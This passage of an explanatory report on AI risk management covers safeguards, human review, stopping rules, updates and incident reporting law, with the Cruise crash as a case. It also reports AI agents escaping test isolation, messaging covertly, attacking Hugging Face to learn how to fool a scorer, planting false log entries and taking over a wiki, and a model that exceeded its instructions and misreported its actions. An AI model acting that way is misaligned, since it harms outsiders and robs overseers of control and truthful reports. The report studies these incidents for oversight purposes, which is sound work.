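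The baseline is harder to measure. Without the agent, a task might have gone to an employee or an older program, or it might not have been worth doing at all. If nobody would have done the task, every error the agent makes is an additional one. Employees' mistakes, like minor crashes between human drivers, also go largely unrecorded, but firms have no police records or insurance claims from which to estimate the missing ones. A firm can create a baseline by randomly assigning similar tasks to the agent and to employees for a month. Reviewers who do not know who did the work can then look for errors in both sets.

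The firm's logs also do not cover harm to outsiders. If an agent overloads another company's website, the evidence is in that company's records, which may not show that the visitor was an agent.

Using Jang's approach to companies without mileage data, an analyst could collect known errors by agents and by employees and compare the kinds of errors each group makes, such as the share that nobody can reverse. A firm that found many irreversible deletions among its agents' errors would know to keep backups, though the comparison would not show whether agents make more errors overall.

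## Choosing safeguards and deciding when to stop

When Amsterdam's pilot showed that its welfare model was hardly better than caseworkers, the city ended the project. Most findings need only a smaller response, such as writing a clearer letter or barring a self-driving car from driving in fog. Someone has to choose the response, carry it out and check whether it worked. It helps to decide beforehand which results would mean stopping altogether.

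### The risk-management cycle

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which will bind the manufacturers of high-risk systems, treats this work as a continuous process throughout the system's life. The steps below follow the European Commission's *Article 9* and use an invented fault in the housing program as an example.

1. The manufacturer identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Here, the vendor finds that a corrected payslip can make a cleaner's income appear twice.
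2. It estimates and evaluates the risks, both in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The vendor expects 40 wrong refusals a year from this fault, and 90 if managers lower the 10% line.
3. It adopts measures against them. The program now merges corrected payslips before it compares incomes.
4. It tests the system before release, against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance. The vendor reruns 10,000 past claims, having decided that more than two wrong refusals from double-counted income would be a failure.
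5. It evaluates new risks that appear in data from actual use. Appeals in July show that holiday pay causes a similar mistake, so the vendor returns to the first step.

Article 9 covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The vendor's risk management cycle would not fix a shortage of city staff to answer appeals, so the city needs its own cycle.

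The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and addresses operators as well as manufacturers. Irigoyen and colleagues summarise its four functions. "Map" establishes the context and the people affected, "Measure" rates likelihood and impact, and "Manage" applies controls and monitoring. Together, these three involve much the same steps as Article 9. "Govern", the fourth, assigns oversight and accountability within the organisation, which the Act covers outside Article 9.

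Under NIST's "Manage" function, an organisation decides whether development or deployment should go ahead, and assigns named people to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Article 9 also gives grounds for stopping, but indirectly, because a manufacturer that cannot reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level does not comply.

### Safeguards in order of strength

Article 9 also ranks the measures. The manufacturer must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give operators information and, where appropriate, training. Factories follow a similar order, because a guard around a blade still protects a tired worker who might miss a warning sign. The seven safeguards below are listed from strongest to weakest on the same principle.

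Not deploying a system is the strongest safeguard, but not always the best one. It removes the system's risks completely, but it also removes the benefits and lets harms continue that the system might have reduced, such as drunk driving or biased decisions by caseworkers.

A redesign removes a hazard at its source and protects people without requiring them to do anything. It has failed if the problem comes back in another form. For example, engineers who retrain a car to ignore drifting plastic bags may find that it now brakes late for a toddler in a white coat.

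Narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is allowed to operate, is usually faster than improving the system. For example, a company can ban night driving today and improve the cameras later. Signs that the restriction is failing include records of cars driving outside the permitted conditions and complaints from people the smaller service leaves out.

Waymo already releases new software in stages. This works only if each stage lasts long enough to reveal a hidden fault. If a fault injures someone once in 100,000 trips, a two-week stage with 1,000 trips a day has only a 13% chance of revealing it.

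A safe fallback limits the damage when something else has gone wrong. It needs attention if the system uses it so often that it becomes normal operation, or if it creates a new hazard, as when a car stops in a lane of moving traffic.

Human review can catch cases the designers did not foresee, but it is hard to tell when it is failing. When a program is accurate, a careful reviewer approves almost everything, and so leaves much the same records as a reviewer who approves everything without reading.

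Warnings are cheap and quick, but they work only if the people at risk read them, understand them and can act on them. They fail to protect pedestrians, for example, who usually haven't seen them.

| Safeguard | Robotaxi fleet | Housing program | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not deploy | The company stays out of a city with trams its cars cannot reliably detect | Caseworkers go on deciding claims | The manufacturer withholds a version that exceeds its instructions |
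| Redesign | A second braking circuit | Corrected payslips count once | The delete command moves files to an archive |
| Narrow the conditions | Dry roads in daylight | Only claimants with one steady salary | Read-only access to one folder |
| Release in stages | 20 cars in one district, then 100 | A random 5% of claims, then 25% | A test account, then one team |
| Safe fallback | The car pulls over | Payments continue while records conflict | The agent halts and restores the last saved version |
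| Human review | Remote staff confirm a manoeuvre | A caseworker decides each proposed refusal | An employee approves each payment |
| Warn users | A message tells passengers to look for cyclists before opening the door | The letter gives the reason and the appeal deadline | A notice lists what the agent does without asking |

Most systems need several safeguards at once. Two safeguards that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if they fail independently, but safeguards often miss the same errors. For example, a caseworker who checks a program's refusal against the same faulty tax file the program used will probably make the same mistake.

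### How well human review works

Human review is popular because it lets an organisation automate most of a decision and still say that a person made it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies can also do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifting the blame for its errors to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt a system.

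Later experiments support much of this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists went from 82% to 46%.

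People can also trust good advice too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. Adding a human reviewer to an accurate program can therefore make its decisions worse.

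People do not always defer to machines, however. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a tool that scored the risk in each call and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had information beyond the score, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. But the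 radiologists also had the scan, so information alone does not guarantee good review.

Review seems to need at least three things:

- **Time.** A caseworker with 300 proposed refusals in a working day of seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. That is enough to read the program's reason but not to phone an employer.
- **Information from another source.** The reviewer of a housing claim should see payslips or speak to the claimant, and could record a provisional view before seeing the program's result.
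- **Authority to overrule.** In Poland, clerks could change the category that a profiling system gave to unemployed people, but they did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). A formal right is worth little if using it means extra paperwork and an argument with a manager.

A low override rate may mean that reviewers are missing errors, or that the program is usually right. The department can check by adding some old claims that contain known errors to the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers catch only 5 of 50 errors, the assessment should not count on human review to protect claimants. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using fictitious images of weapons.

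An agent's owner can save reviewers' attention by requiring approval for fewer actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which eight are irreversible, the share Anthropic found among its customers' agents. An employee who spends 10 seconds approving each action needs nearly three hours. In the same time, the employee could spend 20 minutes on each of the eight irreversible actions. This works only if the software reliably identifies irreversible actions.

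### Accepting the residual risk

Residual risk is the risk left after the chosen safeguards are in place. Article 9 requires this risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A robotaxi company might reasonably accept a hazard that injures one person every ten years, but 20 such hazards would together injure two people a year.

The Act doesn't define "acceptable". Some legal scholars read it as a cost-benefit test, under which a manufacturer has to add a safeguard only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a hardship fund would prevent two evictions a year, each causing €40,000 of damage. The test would require the fund if it cost €60,000 a year, but not if it cost €100,000. Critics object that a family's right to housing assistance should not depend on this calculation. A cost-benefit test is useful for comparing safeguards, but a fixed limit seems a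 better starting point for severe harms to rights.

A draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, lets manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable. It requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no levels, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026). This is understandable in a standard that has to cover both toys and surgical robots, but two manufacturers could follow it and accept very different risks.

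Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, criticise the power this gives to companies, which have an interest in the answer and no duty to ask the people affected. They surveyed 488 Germans about AI for legal advice and mediation, and found that respondents could name a wide range of risks and weigh them against the benefits. A survey could inform the limits that experts apply, though it can't approve a safety case.

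A company should at least make clear who accepts the risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses them. In a robotaxi company, the head of operations might own the risk of night driving. A board committee would oversee that decision, a safety team would advise and watch the data, and internal auditors would check that the others had done their work. The person who accepts the risk needs the power to refuse it, and preferably their bonus should not depend on the launch date.

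The record of the decision can be short. For night driving, it could state the predicted injury rate and its uncertainty, the safeguards the prediction assumes, the options the company rejected, who accepted the risk, and when that acceptance expires. It should also state the limits that would reverse the decision if crossed, and these should be set in advance, like the rating scale in an impact assessment.

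A limit can trigger extra protection instead of a full stop, as OpenAI's capability thresholds do. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which meant it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's rules then required stronger safeguards for the release.

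### A stopping rule for a fleet

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 4 million miles a month, and its safety case predicts one injury crash per million miles, or four a month. The company wants to suspend the service if the true rate is much higher, but not because of one unlucky month. If crashes are independent, they follow the Poisson distribution, and the chance of k crashes in a month is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the monthly average. Adding up these chances shows how likely each possible trigger is to suspend the service if the company counts crashes at the end of each month.

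| Crashes in a month that trigger suspension | False alarm in any one month | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance per month of catching a doubled rate | Average extra crashes before suspension if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.1% | 47% | 55% | 7 |
| 10 | 0.8% | 9% | 28% | 14 |
| 12 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 36 |

With a trigger of ten crashes a month, a fleet that is as safe as predicted has a 0.8% chance of a false alarm each month and a 9% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.992¹²). If the crash rate doubles to eight a month, the rule has a 28% chance of detecting the increase each month, so detection takes three and a half months on average. At four extra crashes a month, that means an average of 14 extra crashes. A lower trigger would detect the problem sooner but would suspend a fleet that is as safe as predicted in nearly half of all years.

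Suspending a fleet over a false alarm can hurt people too. If human drivers would have four injury crashes per million miles, and passengers drove all of the fleet's 4 million miles themselves during a month's suspension, they would have 16 crashes instead of the fleet's usual four. At double its usual rate, the fleet would have eight. A doubled rate can still justify suspending a fleet that is safer than people, because it means that something in the safety case is wrong. Until engineers know what it is, they can't say whether the rate will rise further or whether all the extra victims are cyclists.

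A rule with two levels works better here than a single trigger. At eight crashes, the company could stop expanding, return to the previous software and start an investigation, steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. At ten, it would suspend the service in the affected conditions. It would also suspend the service immediately after any death that the car may have caused, regardless of the crash count, because deaths are too rare for the monthly statistics to be useful.

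The rule also has to define an injury crash, name the person who orders the suspension and state what evidence would end it. If the company checks the last 30 days every morning instead of once a month, it gets more chances to see a bad run, but also more false alarms. Crashes that come in clusters, for instance on an icy weekend, also cause more false alarms.

Software agents can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to stop them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training run halts automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that research systems stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. A thousand agents that each act once every five seconds could take 7,000 actions in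 that time. A stop button therefore works best alongside limits on irreversible actions.

Stopping a system also requires a plan. Robotaxis should finish their trips before they leave the road. Payments should continue when a benefit program is suspended, and an agent that halts halfway through moving a database needs a way to restore the old one.

### Updates and recalls

A software update can invalidate the evidence behind a decision to release a system. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A new model for detecting pedestrians would probably count for a robotaxi, but new colours on its passenger screen would not. For a software agent, the change may come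 from the firm that supplies the underlying model, so the agent can behave differently even though the customer has not changed any settings.

Manufacturers also use updates to repair faults. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 cars because their software could drive them past a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. This counts as a recall under US law even though no car has to go to a garage. Waymo could update its whole fleet within days, while an ordinary recall can take years and miss some owners.

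Installing an update on every car does not prove that it works. Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo introduced an update to fix the problem. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined. Waymo had a reason to prefer the update, which, if it worked, would solve the problem everywhere without interrupting service. Temporarily restricting hours would still have been safer, because it would have protected children while the company found out whether the update worked.

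Medical regulators can approve some updates in advance instead of fully reviewing each one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under its 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a manufacturer of software that finds fractures in X-rays could get permission to retrain it on images from new hospitals if it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a fixed test set. If the plan covered only adults, the manufacturer would have to apply again before the software could be used on children. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, systems that keep learning after release do not need a new assessment for changes that the manufacturer planned at the first one.

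Such plans should compare each update with a fixed limit as well as with the previous version. If a company allows each update to raise the error rate by up to 5%, ten updates could raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The plans suit narrow systems best. They are hard to write for a general-purpose agent, because a new model can change the agent's behavior in thousands of tasks at once.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

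OpenAI had planned to add an update called GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell slightly short of the company's standard for keeping to its assigned task and permissions, and for how it reported its actions to users (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back for directions.

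An agent that both exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is worse than one with either fault alone. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports this truthfully, the firm can limit the damage by reversing the action. Misreporting deprives human reviewers of the information they need to do this. Warnings would have helped little for the same reason, so withholding the model was a sensible choice.

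The case also shows why updates need their own tests. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on the two evaluations that covered these faults. A company that had relied on the earlier model's safety results would have released a less safe product. The predecessor was also a weak baseline. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on the market, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

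Jackson approves of the decision but objects to OpenAI making it. Companies gain from having the best model on sale, some users threatened to switch to a competitor when they heard of the delay, and a rival under the same pressure might release a similar model. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. OpenAI could reply that its staff know the model best and that they did stop it, at some commercial cost. That is evidence of good judgement in one case, but outsiders would not learn which released models a company should have withheld. Jain's reported statement gives no threshold or score, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether a slightly better one would have passed. Publishing the limits before the tests and the results afterwards would answer part of Jackson's objection, even if the company still made the final decision.

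## Reporting and investigating serious incidents

A company that suspends its fleet of self-driving cars after incidents protects people only from its own cars. Other companies could make the same mistake, and an authority can warn them only if it knows what happened. Laws therefore require companies to report serious incidents, which are harms or near-harms above a threshold that the law sets. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns and clear accountability among the aims of such a duty.

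### What a reporting duty has to settle

Suppose a faulty update to the housing program stops 40 families' payments in one night, and one family later loses its home. If the law requires reports only of evictions, the authority learns about that one family, months later. Requiring a report for every payment stopped by mistake would alert the authority to all 40 within days, but it would also bring in reports of thousands of small errors in other cities.

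The law also has to name who reports. The housing department gets the complaints, but only the vendor can trace them to the update. The EU AI Act requires the manufacturer to report to the authority and the operator to inform the manufacturer, so a department that doesn't pass on its complaints can delay the whole process.

Reporting rules need to specify when a deadline starts as well as how long it is. Most deadlines run from the day the company discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can report an incident later than one that checks them every morning.

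The report is more useful to the 40 families if it goes to an authority that can order the vendor to withdraw the update rather than to an office that only collects statistics. Publishing it would help other cities that use the same program, but might expose claimants' details or the vendor's trade secrets.

Finally, investigators need the evidence to be preserved, and a vendor that repairs the program at once may overwrite the version that caused the harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act therefore requires manufacturers to inform the authority before altering a system in ways that could affect a later analysis of the incident's causes. The Act also requires manufacturers and operators to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for benefit decisions, because an appeal can take longer.

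### Three sets of rules

Incident reporting rules differ widely in what they cover. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which covers Level 2 driver assistance and driverless cars. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems. California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

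| | NHTSA's order (driverless cars) | Article 73, EU AI Act | SB 53, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA names | Manufacturers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models |
| To whom | NHTSA | The national authority that supervises the market | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Which events | Crashes with, for example, a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian; lesser crashes with over $1,000 of damage | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | Three kinds that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm; a fourth in which a model deceives its developer and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
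| Deadline | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| What the public sees | Most of the data, except what companies may keep confidential | No routine publication of reports | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
| In force | Yes, in its current form since 16 June 2025 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |

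Two of the three clearly apply today. In a 2026 filing, NHTSA described the third amended version of its order as current, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* confirms the date SB 53 took effect.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act is set to apply from 2 August 2026, but it binds only manufacturers of high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a later regulation moved the main deadline for systems such as benefit programs to 2 December 2027. A vendor could plausibly argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until then. Article 73 also does little for robotaxis, because the EU regulates vehicles mostly through a separate approval law.

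The reporting thresholds differ widely. A robotaxi company has to report a crash that causes $1,000 of damage, whereas one of SB 53's categories starts at $1 billion of damage, or at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Article 73 is broader in another way, because it includes harm that a system causes indirectly. Latham & Watkins (2025) note that the Commission's draft guidance accepts an indirect link, so a family's illness after a wrongful eviction might count even though a landlord carried out the eviction.

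The required contents of a report also vary. Under SB 53, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. This information could fit on one page. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also exempts these reports from public records requests, and McGuireWoods (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

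Article 55 of the EU's AI Act separately requires manufacturers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

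### Cruise and the second movement

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

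Pulling over is a normal way for a Level 4 car to reach a minimal risk condition after a minor collision. In this case, pulling over itself injured someone, so regulators urgently needed to know that the car had moved again after the collision.

Cruise staff briefed city, state and federal officials the next day and showed them a video. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permits, later said that the footage it saw ended at the first stop and that nobody mentioned any further movement. It learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had already shown the DMV the full video.

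The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Staff relied on the video to show the dragging and did not point it out, although more than 100 employees already knew of it. The firm did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

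A bad connection cannot explain the paperwork. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the standing order also left out the dragging.

| Date | Authority | Consequence | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe cars, and misrepresentation of safety information |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty | Withholding information about the crash |
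| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, all for what Cruise told the authorities or left out, not for hitting the woman. But the DMV cited safety as well as misrepresentation when it suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision. If Cruise had briefed the DMV fully on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended the permits, but it could have done so sooner. The cars stayed on the road with the same fault for 22 days after the crash.

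Cruise's chief executive resigned that November, and the driverless taxi service never reopened to the public. General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the omission was not the only reason the service ended. But because of the omission, Cruise lost the regulators' trust and more than a year of driverless business while Waymo expanded.

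### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Cruise knew about its crash within minutes. OpenAI took much longer to learn that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the company made its role public on 21 July. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

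A monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. So reporting had failed inside the company before any outside authority could have been involved. A firm that runs agents needs an internal rule that sets out who reports problems to whom and has a lower threshold for reporting than the law.

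OpenAI invited two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

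The investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers to a test, as news reports had said. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks, but they suspected that the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the agents had nothing to gain from the attack.

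#### How much the investigators could check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They read or searched about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and questioned nine researchers. OpenAI paid no fee but provided computing credits worth roughly $400,000. The investigators had unusually good access for outsiders, which allowed them to correct the public account of the motive.

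The limits were also substantial. The agreement covered what the agents did up to 13 July and why. It did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and repairs were adequate. The investigators could not themselves query the main model or collect data from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that they noted every removal important to their conclusions.

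The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity, but its involvement is still a reason for caution about using it to summarise the evidence.

The reliability of the records was in doubt. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had planted, though these were small and easy to spot. The investigators saw no sign that agents had succeeded in rewriting the logs afterwards, but they could not rule it out. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had already gained administrator rights over systems that held some of the evidence.

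Keeping a capable agent's logs means not deleting them, as with an ordinary program, and also storing a copy where the agent can neither change nor erase it. The copy has to be made continuously, since one made after an alarm is raised may already be corrupted.

#### What the authorities asked for

The first formal demands came on 3 August, when the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve eleven categories of evidence, including records of earlier incidents, any notes that models had left for later versions of themselves, and staff complaints about safeguards. They warned that courts could impose sanctions for lost evidence, and demanded that OpenAI not punish employees who reported wrongdoing. They also asked it to stop this type of test until it had shown that it could run one safely.

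The last request has a drawback, because companies use such tests to learn what a model can do before customers get it. A pause until someone has checked the isolation seems reasonable, but a permanent ban would leave everyone knowing less about what models can do.

Alabama followed with a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The EU's AI Office later requested information, and California sued OpenAI in November.

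Yet OpenAI probably had no duty to tell California about the attack. A senior official in the state's emergency services office told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reported. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic, so only the category for deception could have required a report. That category excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. The exclusion arguably did not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking but not an attack on a real company. But the attack must also have demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is much harder to show.

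The position in the EU is also disputed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a test. The model that did most of the damage was never released, and if all the agents had run on it, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the incident.

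### Who could contradict the company

| | Cruise, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who detected the event | Cruise and people at the scene, within minutes | Hugging Face, days before OpenAI knew of its own role |
| Who held the records | Cruise had the video and the car's data | Hugging Face had its server records, and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts |
| Duty to report | Yes, under NHTSA's order | Not under SB 53, according to a state official; disputed in the EU |
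| Outside check | Authorities could demand the video and punish omissions | METR and Redwood Research, by invitation and within an agreed scope |

OpenAI could hardly have omitted the intrusion from its account, because Hugging Face had its own records and published a technical timeline on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's full report. But Hugging Face could not see why the agents had attacked. OpenAI held that evidence, and outsiders saw it only because the company gave them access.

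In the Cruise case, the crucial evidence was a few seconds of video that the company held. The DMV learned of it because another agency happened to know more. The DMV could then take away Cruise's permits, a power METR lacks.

Victims of a benefit-decision system have less access to evidence than either Hugging Face or the DMV. A claimant has a letter and perhaps some payslips, while the city and its vendor hold all the logs. An authority supervising such systems should therefore be able to get the logs directly, without relying on the operator's summary.

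A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has. The NTSB investigates plane crashes in the United States. It can take possession of the wreckage and flight recorders, compel testimony and publish its findings without the airline's approval. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators who depend on a company's invitation have to consider whether they will be invited again. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of discouraging companies affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their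 conclusions.

### Too few reports and too many

Companies can under-report without hiding anything, because they may not notice an incident or it may fall below the reporting threshold. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to exchange messages, leaving roughly 17,000 posts. Outside researchers found them and published a report in September. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). According to The Next Web, the company's leaders had known for weeks. Nobody has shown any measurable harm, so no fixed deadline clearly applied, although OpenAI eventually filed a report with the Commission.

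Under SB 53, a developer must report an event that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm only if it shows both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting should come before investigation, because often nobody can tell whether an event meets this test until someone has investigated it. They would make companies report unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures before harm results, including in unreleased models. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

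Low thresholds bring the opposite problem, because a serious fault can go unnoticed among many reports of minor incidents. In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026) complains on behalf of a small company that NHTSA's definition of a crash includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. The IIHS study of robotaxi crashes supports part of this complaint, since its researchers thought that people would have reported only about a fifth of the incidents to the police. If an analyst needs half an hour for each report, 10,000 reports a year take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about three people.

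Reports of minor incidents help an authority spot a pattern before someone dies. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* defends mandatory reporting as essential to the agency's work. The sensible compromise is to require shorter reports for minor incidents instead of raising the reporting threshold. NHTSA already does something similar when it lets companies report less serious crashes once a month. An AI developer could send a few lines each time a system escapes its test environment, and a full report with logs only if the escape affected outsiders or the authority asked for more.

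A short first notice is also better because early accounts of an incident can be wrong. The 15 attorneys general wrote that the agents' goal was to steal an answer key. That was the accepted account in early August, but it turned out to be mostly wrong. Article 73 lets the manufacturer file an incomplete first report and complete it later. A company should not be punished for an early mistake that it corrects, but Cruise's omission was different because the company already knew the missing fact.

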